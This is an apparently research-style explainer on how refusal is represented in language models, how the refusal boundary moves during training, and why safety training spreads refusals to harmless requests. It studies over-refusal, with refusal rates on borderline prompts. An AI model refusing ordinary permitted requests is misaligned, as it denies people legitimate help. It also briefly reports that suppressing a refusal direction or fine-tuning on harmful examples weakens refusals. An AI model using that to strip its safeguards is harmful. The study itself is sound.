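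We can learn little about the boundary's shape from rates this close to 100%, because a large enough push will take nearly every request across. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts also rose together at weaker settings, which is more informative. An exception was the push for incomplete questions in Qwen-7B, which left the two rates at 50% and 47%.

To explain the common effect, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a representation into a small number of active features. They found a core of features shared by many kinds of refusal and a long tail of features specific to one or a few. The core does not explain everything, because the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the non-safety requests, such as those with missing information, when the researchers suppressed the safety direction.

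A boundary made of several flat pieces would fit these results. Suppose a model refuses a request if either its harm score or its missing-information score is above 10, and the two scores are perpendicular coordinates. The answered region then has two flat sides that meet at a corner. A request with scores of 12 and 3 reaches the boundary by losing 2 points of harm. A request with scores of 12 and 12 has to lose 2 points of each, and its shortest path is a diagonal of length 2.8 that is perpendicular to neither side. The single-surface formula works for the first request but fails for the second.

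### Recognising harm and refusing are separate

Arditi and colleagues computed $R$ from harmful and harmless requests, so it could reflect a judgement that a request is harmful, a decision to refuse it, or both. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues distinguished the judgement from the decision. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, they found a harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the tokens that follow it, which the chat format adds automatically. Interventions showed that one can change without the other. A model can answer a disguised request while still representing it internally as harmful.

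Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, looked for signals specific to one kind of harm. They computed a harm vector $v_c$ for each of 11 categories from 100 pairs of closely matched harmful and harmless prompts. They then removed the part that lies along the general harm vector, whose unit vector is $\hat v_g$:

$$\tilde v_c = v_c - (v_c \cdot \hat v_g)\,\hat v_g.$$

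Adding the remainder $\tilde v_c$ to harmless requests still made three models more likely to describe those requests as harmful, especially when the remainder came from the hate or adult content category. The ranking of the 11 categories by this effect was almost the same in every model, with rank correlations from 0.89 to 0.97. Adding the remainders could also cause refusals, but the rankings for that effect were less similar across models, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.80.

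In Qwen2.5-7B, the remainder for hate raised the share of harmless requests that the model called harmful by 60.6 percentage points but made it refuse only 1.0% of the harmless requests. The remainder for illegal activity raised the share called harmful by 5.1 points and made the model refuse 7.1%. The surface that separates "harmful" from "harmless" inside this model therefore differs from the refusal boundary, and a request's distance from one is a poor guide to its distance from the other.

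The same experiments confirm that a direction's effect depends on the layer. Each remainder was perpendicular to general harm at the layer where the researchers added it, but in later layers it usually moved the representation towards general harm, and by more than random perpendicular directions did. A flat surface at one layer can correspond to a curved surface at an earlier layer because the computation between them is not linear.

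### Where borderline requests lie

If over-refusal comes from a boundary in slightly the wrong place, borderline requests should lie close to it. Pan and colleagues looked for this in the last layer of several models, using about 1,000 hard prompts from OR-Bench as the borderline cases, along with plainly harmless and plainly harmful prompts. They used principal component analysis (PCA) to plot the representations along the two directions in which they varied most. The three groups formed separate clusters, with the borderline prompts often between the other two.

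They then used this geometry to find harmless prompts that a model was likely to refuse. Their method, RASS, starts with 120 harmless prompts per language that several models had refused. It computes the average shift from harmful prompts to these, then selects new harmless prompts whose own shift from a harmful original points the same way. The resulting test set has 8,400 prompts in seven languages. Llama-2-7b refused 61.3% of the selected English prompts, compared with 6.0% of the pool they came from. But for the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, the rate rose only from 1.6% to 2.1%.

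The increase for Llama 2 shows that representations contain information about which harmless prompts the model will refuse. It is weaker evidence about distance from the boundary, because RASS measures resemblance to prompts that models are already known to refuse, and a method could measure that resemblance and produce a similar increase without locating any boundary. Training on the selected prompts also reduced Llama 2's refusal rate on the hard OR-Bench prompts only slightly, from 76.5% to 73.8%, compared with 75.1% after training on randomly chosen prompts.

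Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, report that borderline requests fall among the harmful ones in models' internal representations. They took 100 malicious prompts, 100 everyday instructions and 100 borderline prompts, and trained simple classifiers to separate the first two groups using representations from Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The classifiers separated these two groups well on prompts held back from training, and they labelled most of the borderline prompts malicious. A repeat with 1,000 prompts per group gave the same result.

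The choice of harmless examples may explain part of this. Everyday instructions seldom mention killing or poison, so a classifier can tell them from malicious prompts by detecting an alarming subject. Borderline prompts also have alarming subjects, by design. Zhang and colleagues' result shows that borderline prompts resemble malicious ones more than everyday ones, but not whether the model has some other way of telling borderline and malicious prompts apart.

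A third study found that the representations of borderline requests lie among those of harmless ones. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, gave Llama-3.1-8B harmless tasks with alarming content, such as translating a question about making chlorine gas into French. In the middle layers, the representations clustered mainly by task. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher for tighter and better separated clusters, peaked at 0.45 for prompts grouped by task and at 0.17 for prompts within a task grouped by whether the model refused. A wrongly refused translation request was close to the translation requests the model answered. The average direction from answered to wrongly refused requests had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the refusal direction for harmful requests, and it differed between tasks.

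The sample had only 48 wrongly refused prompts from two tasks, and prompts built on the same template are bound to cluster together. But the result is compatible with the other two results. A request can share most of its features with harmless requests, and so be close to them overall, while a few features that matter for refusal put it on the wrong side of the boundary. The group it appears to belong to depends on what the other prompts in the comparison have in common.

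### What two-dimensional plots can show

Much of the evidence about location comes from scatter plots, which flatten thousands of dimensions into two. Some conclusions drawn from a PCA plot also hold in the full space. If a straight line separates two groups in the plot, a flat surface separates the same points in the full space. Any two points are also at least as far apart in the full space as they are in the plot.

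Two groups that overlap in a two-dimensional plot may be fully separate in the dimensions it leaves out, and a request that appears to sit on the border may be far from it. The two axes in Zhang and colleagues' plot of Llama 3's last layer account for only 47% of the variance.

What the plot omits may be exactly what separates the groups, because PCA selects for variation and knows nothing about refusal. Imagine two bell-shaped clouds whose centres differ by $(4, 1)$. Both have a standard deviation of 4 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second. Almost all the variation is along the first axis, but a cut-off there misclassifies 31% of points. A cut-off along the line joining the two centres is hardly better, at 30%. The best direction divides each difference by the variance along its axis:

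$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_2) = \left(\tfrac{4}{16},\ \tfrac{1}{0.25}\right) = (0.25,\ 4).$$

The direction that best separates individual requests misclassifies 13% of them and is 72° away from the line between the centres. Most researchers compute $R$ as the difference between averages, so their $R$ can point well away from that direction.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports this pattern in real models when comparing refusals with wrong answers. The difference between the two averages had 96% of its length in the plane of the top two components. The direction that separated individual cases had only 47% of its length there, so it tilted about 62° out of the plane. A plot of that plane shows the two averages clearly but hides most of the boundary's orientation.

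Plots made with t-SNE, which Dabas and colleagues used when looking for the best layer, require even more caution. The method is designed to keep neighbouring points together but distorts larger distances, so a straight line in the plot doesn't correspond to any particular shape in the full space.

Using all the dimensions creates a different problem, because a flat surface in 4,096 dimensions can separate any 4,097 points in general position, whatever their labels. Dabas and colleagues found a flat surface that perfectly separated refused from answered requests and took this as support for the linear picture, but with only a few hundred prompts, perfect separation is guaranteed. The meaningful test is whether the surface also separates prompts that were not used to fit it.

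### When a flat approximation works

Flat surfaces can pass that test. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) compared three forms of prompt across 108 matched sets and computed a difference-of-averages direction at each layer. On held-out prompts, position along this direction predicted refusal with an AUROC above 0.95 from layer 31 onward, and between 0.996 and 0.998 in layers 50 to 55. The three forms of prompt were already separable at layer 1, long before the direction predicted refusal well, so a surface that separates kinds of prompt does not necessarily mark the refusal boundary. To locate that boundary, researchers have to fit the surface to the model's actual refusals, at a layer where they are predictable.

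The approximation also works better for similar requests than for all requests at once. Maskey and colleagues tried to correct over-refusals by shifting representations along the general refusal direction. Over-refusals fell from 55% to 25%, but correct refusals of harmful requests fell even more, from 65% to 20%. Shifts fitted to each task removed the over-refusals entirely but still cut correct refusals to 30%. We would expect the task-specific shifts to do better if the boundary is roughly flat within each task but its orientation differs between tasks.

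The refusal direction can also differ between languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that the direction for Belarusian was close to the English one, while the direction for Bashkir was almost exactly perpendicular to it at the layer used for English. The Bashkir signal peaked five to ten layers later, so a surface fitted to English would be at the wrong layer and the wrong angle for Bashkir.

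A flat surface is therefore a reasonable local model for requests of one kind, in one language and at one layer, if the shift to the boundary is short. Ranking such requests by their position along a fitted direction is less demanding than predicting how far each must move. The correlation of 0.63 shows how rough those predictions can be. Researchers also have to fit the surface again after further training.

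## How can the movement of the boundary be described mathematically?

Each training step can move the refusal boundary slightly. The equation mathematicians use for moving surfaces, such as the edge of a melting block of ice, also applies to the boundary of a classifier. We can use it to calculate how fast the boundary is moving at any point and how fast a particular request's distance to the boundary is changing.

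### The boundary as a level set

The equation needs a space in which positions can change smoothly, such as the brightness values of an image's pixels or the activations inside a language model. Let $m(x,t)$ be the refusal margin at position $x$ and training time $t$. The boundary is the set of positions where the margin is zero:

$$\Gamma(t) = \{x : m(x,t) = 0\}.$$

Mathematicians call this the zero level set of $m$. It resembles the coastline on a map, which joins the points at a height of zero. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) point out in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* that, for a network with two classes and smooth activation functions, the set is almost certain to be a proper surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it.

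In 1988, Stanley Osher and James Sethian proposed tracking a moving surface by tracking a function like $m$ instead of the surface itself. *Dynamic Level Sets* (2026) notes that surfaces tracked this way can merge or split while the rule that governs the function stays the same.

To derive the equation, follow a point $x(t)$ that stays on the boundary as the boundary moves. Its margin is always zero, so $m(x(t),t) = 0$. Differentiating with the chain rule gives

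$$m_t + \nabla m \cdot x'(t) = 0.$$

Here $m_t$ is the rate at which the margin changes at a fixed position. The gradient $\nabla m$ points in the direction in which the margin rises fastest, which on the boundary means straight into the refused region. Dividing the gradient by its length gives the unit normal $n = \nabla m / \|\nabla m\|$, and the boundary's velocity in that direction is $V = n \cdot x'(t)$. Since $\nabla m \cdot x'(t) = V\|\nabla m\|$, we get

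$$m_t + V\|\nabla m\| = 0, \qquad V = -\frac{m_t}{\|\nabla m\|}.$$

The first of these is the level-set equation, where $V$ is the normal velocity. Movement along the surface drops out because sliding a point along the boundary does not move the boundary. When a model is losing its refusals, the margin falls, so $m_t$ is negative. The minus sign then makes $V$ positive, which means the boundary advances into the refused region.

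The equation follows from the chain rule alone, so it holds for any margin that changes smoothly, but it doesn't explain why the boundary moves. Physicists get the velocity from a separate physical law and use the equation to predict where the surface will go. In training, the optimiser changes the weights, which changes the margin, and the equation is usually used to calculate the velocity from that change.

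### From the surface to a single request

A request changes sides when its distance to the boundary reaches zero, so we also want to know how fast that distance changes. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) derived a formula for this speed while studying image classifiers in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*.

Take a refused request at a fixed position $x$. Let $\hat x(t)$ be the nearest point on the boundary and $R(t) = \|\hat x(t) - x\|$ the distance to it. The shortest path from a point to a surface meets the surface at a right angle. The margin rises from the boundary towards $x$, so the unit vector from $x$ to $\hat x$ is $-n$. The boundary speed $s$ is therefore

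$$s = \frac{dR}{dt} = \frac{\hat x - x}{R}\cdot \hat x'(t) = -n \cdot \hat x'(t) = -V = \frac{m_t}{\|\nabla_x m\|}.$$

The margin at a fixed position depends on time only through the weights $\theta$, so $m_t = \nabla_\theta m \cdot \theta'(t)$, where $\theta'(t)$ is the rate at which training changes the weights. Substituting this gives the formula of Xu and colleagues:

$$s = \frac{\nabla_\theta m(\hat x, \theta)\cdot \theta'(t)}{\|\nabla_x m(\hat x,\theta)\|}.$$

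The numerator is the rate at which training raises the margin at the nearest boundary point, and the denominator is the slope of the margin there. In plain gradient descent, $\theta'(t)$ is a sum of contributions from the training examples, so the numerator is too. (The coupling kernel, which helps to explain over-refusal, is a table of such contributions.)

The signs of $V$ and $s$ are easy to confuse. $V$ is always measured towards refusal, while the boundary speed $s$ is measured relative to one request, so its sign depends on which side of the boundary that request is on. For an answered request, the vector from $x$ to $\hat x$ points along $+n$, so $s = V$. For a refused request, it points along $-n$, so $s = -V$.

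| Request | Margin at nearest boundary point | $V$ | $s$ | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | Falling | Positive | Negative | Approaches |
| Refused | Rising | Negative | Positive | Moves away |
| Answered | Falling | Positive | Positive | Moves away |
| Answered | Rising | Negative | Negative | Approaches |

Xu and colleagues don't need the last two rows because they consider only images that the classifier gets right. They define the margin as the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class, so it is positive for all of those images.

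The slope is in the denominator, so the boundary moves fastest where the margin is flattest. Similarly, a 10-centimetre rise in the sea moves the waterline 20 centimetres across a beach that climbs one metre in every two, but 10 metres across a beach that climbs one metre in every hundred. A small change in the margin can therefore move the boundary past many requests if the margin hardly varies between them.

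If training only doubles every logit, the raw margin changes away from the boundary, but the boundary speed is zero because the margin at the boundary remains zero. The formula also gives the same speed whether we measure the margin in log-odds or as the probability of refusal minus one half. It gives the boundary speed only if we evaluate both the numerator and the denominator at the boundary. At the request itself, the same ratio gives the speed of the level set passing through the request, which may differ from the boundary speed.

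The formula can also fail when the boundary changes topology, meaning that pieces of it merge, split, appear or vanish. Suppose that requests lie along a line and the margin is $m(x,t) = x^2 - (1-t)$. At $t = 0$ the model answers requests between −1 and 1 and refuses the rest. The interval of answered requests shrinks until it disappears at $t = 1$. For a refused request at $x = 2$, the distance to the boundary is $2 - \sqrt{1-t}$, which grows at a speed of $1/(2\sqrt{1-t})$. The speed is 0.5 at $t = 0$, 1 at $t = 0.75$ and 5 at $t = 0.99$, and it tends to infinity as the interval vanishes. After that there is no boundary, so the distance is undefined. Xu and colleagues warn of this case. They also note that the nearest boundary point can jump from one part of the boundary to another, so their formula describes only the part being followed.

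### The measurement on image classifiers

Xu and colleagues used the formula to check whether adversarial training pushes the boundary away from the training images, as intended. This method trains a classifier on images with small alterations chosen to cause mistakes.

They used a ResNet-18 network and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and allowed alterations of up to 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel. One copy of the network, which had received ordinary training, correctly classified 85% of unaltered images but none of the altered ones. The other, which had received some adversarial training, correctly classified 75% of unaltered images and 42% of altered ones. The researchers updated each copy once with adversarial training on one batch of images, then computed the distance and boundary speed for every image in the batch that the network classified correctly.

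The boundary moved towards 28.8% of the images within 8/255 of it in the first network, and 29.4% in the second. The images it moved towards were in the batch used to compute the update. The update probably helped the batch as a whole, but it brought these images closer to being misclassified.

Xu and colleagues then designed a training method that adds a penalty of $\frac{1}{\alpha}e^{-\alpha R}$ for each image near the boundary, where $\alpha$ sets how heavily the closest images are weighted. On the ordinarily trained network, among images within 4/255 of the boundary, the method lowered the share with an approaching boundary from 29.2% to 15.3%. The benefit after full training was modest, with a larger network classifying 54.7% of altered images correctly, compared with 53.2% for standard adversarial training.

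The experiment used small image classifiers from 2023, and the percentages don't carry over to refusal. It does show that an average margin is a poor guide to individual requests, because a single update can move the boundary away from most of them and towards others.

### When the points move too

The pixels of a photograph stay the same while a classifier trains, so only the boundary moves. Inside a language model, training also changes the representation $h(t)$ of each request. The margin of a request then changes for two reasons:

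$$\frac{dm}{dt} = m_t + \nabla_h m \cdot h'(t).$$

The first term is the movement of the surface and the second is the movement of the point. The boundary speed gains a second term in the same way. For a refused request,

$$s = \frac{m_t}{\|\nabla_h m\|} + n \cdot h'(t),$$

with $m_t$, the slope and $n$ all taken at the nearest boundary point. A representation that drifts towards the boundary makes the second term negative.

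For a flat boundary in two dimensions, let $m = w \cdot h - b$, where $b$ is the threshold for refusal. The table shows one request before and after fine-tuning, and two hypothetical cases in which only the boundary or only the point has moved.

| Case | $w$ | $b$ | $h$ | $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | (2, 1) | 1.00 |
| Only the surface moves | (0.5, 0.8) | 1.1 | (2, 1) | 0.70 |
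| Only the point moves | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | (1.8, 0.9) | 0.80 |
| After | (0.5, 0.8) | 1.1 | (1.8, 0.9) | 0.52 |

The margin falls by 0.48. If we move the surface first, the surface accounts for 0.30 of the fall and the point for 0.18. If we move the point first, the point accounts for 0.20 and the surface for 0.28. The difference of 0.02 is the product of the two changes, $\Delta w \cdot \Delta h$, which is counted with whichever part we move second. It is small enough to ignore here, but it can be large when two checkpoints are far apart. The distance to the boundary falls slightly less than the margin, from 1.00 to 0.55, because $w$ has become shorter.

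Splitting the change in margin between the surface and the point sometimes has no useful meaning. Suppose $w = (1,0)$, $h = (2,0)$ and $b = 1$, which gives a margin of 1. If training rotates both vectors by 90 degrees, to $w = (0,1)$ and $h = (0,2)$, the margin is still 1 and the model behaves as before. But if we move the surface first, we attribute a fall of 2 to the surface and a rise of 2 to the point.

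This matters when researchers measure a fine-tuned model against the original model's geometry. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, used two kinds of measurement that roughly correspond to the two kinds of movement. They first found a set of $k$ perpendicular refusal directions in the original model, the columns of a matrix $B_0$. Their anchored analysis keeps these directions fixed and measures how much of a harmful request's representation lies along them:

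$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\|B_0^\top h\|}{\|h\|}.$$

Their comparative analysis finds the directions again at a later checkpoint, as $B_t$, and measures how far they have turned:

$$\text{drift} = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\|B_0^\top B_t\|_*.$$

The nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Drift is 0 if the two sets of directions span the same space and 1 if the spaces are perpendicular.

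Asif and Amiri fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples. Alignment fell steadily, while drift and the attack success rate rose together. It seems that both the points and the refusal directions moved. But rotating both together would also lower alignment and raise drift, without weakening refusal. The rise in the attack success rate shows that some of the change weakened refusal, but alignment and drift can't show how much of it did. Alignment also ignores sign, so a representation pointing directly away from refusal gets the same score as one pointing directly towards it. Neither measure includes the threshold $b$, which can move the boundary without turning it.

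How much of the movement comes from the surface and how much from the points also depends on the layer. At the input, only the surface can move, because the text of a request never changes. In the space of first-token logits, only the points can move, because the boundary is always where the strongest refusal logit equals the strongest compliance logit. At a layer in between, changes to the weights below it move the points, and changes to the weights above it move the surface. Anyone who says that fine-tuning "moved the boundary and left the representations alone" therefore needs to specify a layer.

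Guo and colleagues found that after they fine-tuned a model on 100 harmless examples, the signal for refusing harmful requests still grew through the middle and late layers, but the signal for compliance grew earlier and overtook it. This suggests that a boundary drawn at a middle layer moved more than the points representing the requests did.

### A learning method built on a moving boundary

*Continual Learning as a Multiphase Moving-Boundary Problem* (Khilar, 2026) uses the level-set equation to control training, rather than to describe a boundary that training moves. Continual learning means training a model on a series of tasks without losing what it learned on the earlier ones. Khilar compares continual learning to water freezing. In this analogy, inputs that the model has already learned to handle are solid, the rest are liquid, and the boundary between them advances as the model learns.

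In physics this is the Stefan problem. The ice advances at a speed inversely proportional to the latent heat $L$, the energy that water must lose in order to freeze. Khilar replaces the flow of heat with the local density of new training data, called the demand:

$$\phi_t + V\|\nabla\phi\| = 0, \qquad V = \frac{\text{demand}}{L}.$$

A small second network stores $\phi$, the signed distance to the boundary, which is negative inside the solid region, where the training loss penalises the main network for changing its outputs. Many of the numerical methods come from *A coupled Kolmogorov-Arnold Network and Level-Set framework for evolving interfaces* (2026), which tracks the surface between physical solids and liquids.

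If $\phi$ is a signed distance, its value is the distance to the boundary and its slope is exactly 1, so the boundary's velocity is $-\phi_t$. The level-set equation doesn't preserve this slope, so Khilar has to restore it at intervals. Ordinary training never imposes a slope of 1 on a refusal margin, so the formula for boundary speed must include the slope.

The experiments use points in a plane, arranged in five concentric rings with outer radii of $\sqrt{1}$ to $\sqrt{5}$, and each ring is one task. The rule for labelling the points rotates from ring to ring, so learning one ring tends to overwrite what was learned on the previous one. Khilar measures forgetting as the average drop from the best accuracy on each earlier task to the final accuracy on that task.

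| Method | Average accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, one ring after another | 51.4% | 0.60 |
| Moving frontier | 92.3% | 0.02 |
| Storing and replaying old examples | 94.0% | 0.06 |

When Khilar raised the latent heat from 0.5 to 8, the frontier moved more slowly and protected about half of the learned region instead of all of it, and forgetting rose from 0.02 to 0.21. The setting suits the method unusually well because each task occupies its own region of a space with only two dimensions.

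The method failed when the frontier had two pieces. Khilar tested two discs that grow until they merge. The second network could represent the discs before and after the merger when trained directly on the correct shapes. But when the frontier had to advance by itself from the data, the solid region had shrunk to nothing by the first stage, where the disc radius was 0.7, although the discs don't touch until the radius reaches 1.2. According to Khilar, this happened because each position takes its velocity from the nearest point on the frontier, and midway between the discs the nearest point can switch from one to the other, which makes the direction of movement unstable. A refusal boundary made of several pieces could cause similar problems for any method that relies on nearest points.

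Khilar's frontier also differs from a refusal boundary because it marks the region where the model should stop changing, rather than the divide between refused and answered requests. Khilar chose the law for how the frontier moves, and the results don't suggest that refusal boundaries follow a similar one.

### Why text is harder than images

Written requests consist of separate tokens, so the gradient $\nabla_x m$ doesn't exist for them. A researcher can compute a gradient with respect to the embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for each token, but the nearest boundary point in that space usually doesn't correspond to any text.

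*Safety for Whom?* (2026), a study of refusals on political prompts, represents the boundary with pairs of prompts. Each pair has one harmful and one harmless prompt on the same topic, which differ only in what the user wants. If a model refuses the harmful prompt and answers the harmless one, the boundary passes between them. If it refuses both after more training, the boundary has moved past the harmless prompt. This method detects when the boundary crosses a prompt, but doesn't measure how far or how fast it moves.

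There is also no agreed way to measure the distance between prompts. A count of changed words would put two paraphrases with no words in common far apart, even though they ask for the same thing. Distances between the model's representations of prompts are easy to compute, but they depend on which layer is used and change during training.

Distances can also be uninformative in spaces with many dimensions. Two random points in a unit square are on average 0.52 apart, with a standard deviation of 0.25, about half of the average. In a unit cube with 4,096 dimensions, the average is about 26.1 and the standard deviation about 0.24, so nearly all pairs are the same distance apart, to within a few per cent. Burfitt and colleagues argue that this effect is why many distance-based methods fail in high dimensions, and they measure the area of the boundary in image classifiers instead. The effect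 should be weaker for real representations, which are far from random and vary mostly along fewer directions. It could still make a ranking of requests by distance sensitive to small errors.

Finding the boundary is a further difficulty. It is tempting to assume that a model is most sensitive to changes in its input at the boundary, where its decision flips. Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, prove that this need not be so. They consider two classes whose examples form bell-shaped clouds of equal size and spread. If $r$ is the signed distance from the boundary, an ideal classifier trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, has log-odds of $\alpha r$ for some constant $\alpha$. The slope of the log-odds is $\alpha$ everywhere. The slope of the probability is

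$$\frac{\alpha}{4}\,\text{sech}^2\!\left(\frac{\alpha r}{2}\right),$$

which does peak at the boundary. So the same classifier has a peak in sensitivity or none, depending on which output we look at.

With three classes, sensitivity can be lowest at the boundary. In a symmetrical arrangement of three clouds, this happens where the two tied classes each have a probability between 1/3 and about 0.38, so that the third class is nearly as likely as they are. A hidden layer can also be less sensitive at the boundary than away from it. Panahi and colleagues construct a network whose hidden layer has a sensitivity of 1.01 on the boundary and 2.04 at a distance of 1 from it, because one of its two hidden units responds strongly at that distance but has no effect on the decision. These results are theorems about idealised classes, with checks on very small networks. They still show that we can't,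 in general, find the boundary by looking for where a model is most sensitive, or assume that the slope at a request equals the slope at the boundary.

### What researchers have computed for refusal

There appears to be no published calculation of a full boundary speed for refusal. The closest is by Chen and colleagues, who computed how one training step should change the margin of a borderline request. If $g_r$ and $g_a$ are the gradients of the loss for a refusal and for a helpful answer to that request, and $\bar g$ is the average gradient for a set of harmful requests with refusals as their targets, then a step of size $\eta$ along $-\bar g$ changes the margin by

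$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,(g_r - g_a)\cdot \bar g.$$

This corresponds to the numerator of the boundary speed, but Chen and colleagues evaluate it at the request instead of at the nearest boundary point, and they don't divide by a slope. It therefore predicts how the request's margin will change, and the margin can change quickly even when the boundary moves slowly.

They also tested how well the prediction holds for a step of realistic size. They used 200 harmful and 200 borderline requests and the checkpoints saved after each of five passes through the training data. For each borderline request, they computed the predicted change, took the step and measured the actual change. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.24 for Llama-2-7B-Chat, 0.35 for Llama-2-13B-Chat and 0.37 for Gemma-7B-it, where 1 would mean the formula ranked all the changes correctly.

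The formula therefore gives only a little information about which margins will move most, even one step ahead. One likely reason is that it assumes the margin changes linearly. In the shrinking island example, the initial speed of 0.5 predicts a distance of 1.5 at $t = 1$, but the true distance reaches 2 and the boundary disappears. Rounding errors could also contribute if the actual changes were very small. The error may be larger in real training because AdamW, the optimiser Chen and colleagues used, rescales the update for each weight and so doesn't move the weights exactly along $-\bar g$.

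A cruder estimate would need no derivatives. Researchers could repeat Dabas and colleagues' search for the smallest shift along the refusal direction at two checkpoints, then divide the change in the shift's length by the number of training steps between them. This would give an average boundary speed along that direction, which would include the movement of both the surface and the points. The search would need finer increments than the ten that Dabas and colleagues used, since it would miss any movement smaller than one increment.

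## Why does safety training make models refuse harmless requests?

Safety training pairs harmful requests with refusals. It usually also makes models refuse more borderline requests, such as how to kill a Python process, even though nothing in the training examples requires this. Two studies from 2026 trace the problem to the model's use of the same weights for all requests. A training step on one request therefore also changes the replies to others, especially those the model processes in a similar way.

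### How one training example affects another request

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) shows how a training step on one request changes a model's predictions for another. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) gives the full derivation.

Let $z(x)$ be the logits for the first token of the reply to request $x$, and let $J(x)$ be the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the weights. By the chain rule, a step of size $\eta$ on request $x$ with target $y$ changes the weights by $-\eta J(x)^\top G(x,y)$, where $G$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits. Multiplying by $J(x')$ gives the change in the logits for another request $x'$. Converting logits to log-probabilities adds one more factor:

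$$\Delta \log p(x') = -\eta\, A(x')\, K(x',x)\, G(x,y) + O(\eta^2), \qquad K(x',x) = J(x')J(x)^\top.$$

$G$ is the prediction gap, the model's token probabilities for $x$ minus a vector with 1 for the target token and 0 for the rest. It shrinks to zero as the model becomes certain of the target, so training on a request that the model already refuses firmly has little effect on its responses to other requests.

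$K$ is the coupling kernel, which Ren calls the empirical neural tangent kernel. It has a row for each possible token at $x'$ and a column for each possible token at $x$. Each entry measures how much a weight change that raises the column token's logit at $x$ also raises the row token's logit at $x'$.

$A$ subtracts the probability-weighted average of the logit changes from each change, which keeps the total probability at 1. This doesn't affect the first-token refusal margin because it subtracts the same amount from every logit.

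For example, suppose a reply can begin with only a refusal token or a compliance token. The model refuses harmful request $x$ with probability 20%, so training it to refuse gives a prediction gap of $(-0.8, 0.8)$. If $\eta = 0.1$ and $K$ is 5 times the identity matrix, the logits for $x'$ change by $(0.4, -0.4)$ and its refusal margin rises by 0.8. If the model refused $x'$ with probability 10% before the step, that probability rises to 20%, although $x'$ was not in the training data.

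The last weight matrix in a model shows why similar requests are coupled. This matrix turns the final representation $h$ into logits, and its contribution to the kernel is

$$\bigl(h(x') \cdot h(x)\bigr)\, I.$$

If the two representations point in broadly the same direction, the dot product is positive, so training the model to refuse $x$ also raises the refusal logit for $x'$. Earlier matrices contribute similar products, each multiplied by a matrix that can strengthen, weaken or reverse the effect.

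The formula describes one small step. It applies to a whole training run only if the kernel stays roughly the same. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) notes that theory guarantees this only for very wide networks with small learning rates. For language models, Ren and Sutherland checked a weaker claim, that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable.

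Ren and Sutherland suggest that some hallucinations may occur because a fine-tuned model answers one question with phrases it learned for another. Over-refusal looks similar, in that the model may answer a harmless request with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", a phrase it learned for harmful ones.

### Both kinds of refusal rise together

In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied the formula to safety training. They fine-tuned the base models Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals.

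As training progressed, the models gave safe replies to more harmful prompts but also refused more borderline ones. The rate of safe replies to harmful prompts passed 90% in the two larger models and reached 75% in the smallest, while the refusal rate for borderline prompts passed 20%. Over-refusal also varied by test set. Qwen2.5-7B refused 13% of the borderline prompts in OKTest but 66% of those in OR-Bench.

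Lu and colleagues also tracked the probability of refusal for three prompts. The harmful one asked about "terminating people I don't like", the borderline one asked how to eliminate jobs at a company, and the ordinary one asked what happens when a hurricane forms. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the refusal probability for the hurricane question reached about 10% in the early and middle parts of training, but it barely changed in the two larger models.

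One prompt of each kind is weak evidence, but the researchers repeated the test on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 250 borderline, 300 harmful and 300 ordinary prompts. The average refusal probability rose sharply for all three groups. The finding that refusals spread to ordinary requests is therefore well supported for this model, the smallest tested, but not for the others.

The 10% figure may also be too high. Lu and colleagues add up the probabilities of a list of refusal phrases, and some phrases on the list are the beginnings of others. A reply that starts "I'm not able to provide you with" counts twice, under that phrase and under "I'm not able".

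To test whether coupling could explain the shared rise, they measured the kernel between 25 harmful, 25 borderline and 25 ordinary prompts. The full kernel is too large to compute, so they approximated it using only the likeliest tokens and some of the weights. They then reduced it to a single number,

$$\frac{\|K(x',x)\|_F}{\|K(x',x')\|_F},$$

where the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The average for harmful and borderline prompts was high from the start and stayed fairly stable throughout safety training. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model learns to treat the two kinds of prompt alike during pretraining, and that safety training then spreads refusals from one to the other.

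### What the size of the kernel leaves out

A norm is never negative, so it shows how strongly two requests are coupled but not whether training on one makes the model more or less likely to refuse the other. In the two-token example, these three kernels all have a norm of about 7.1:

| Kernel | Change in the refusal margin of $x'$ |
|---|---|
| 5 on the diagonal, 0 elsewhere | +0.8 |
| 0 on the diagonal, 5 elsewhere | −0.8 |
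| 3.5 everywhere | 0 |

The observed rise in refusals suggests that the effect is usually positive, but the kernel measurement doesn't show this independently.

The score also depends on the size of the gradients. Doubling $J(x)$ doubles the score, even if the two requests' gradients are no better aligned. Gradient size might explain an odd result in the same study, in which ordinary prompts were more strongly coupled to borderline prompts than to each other. Lu and colleagues suggest that flaws in pretraining cause this result.

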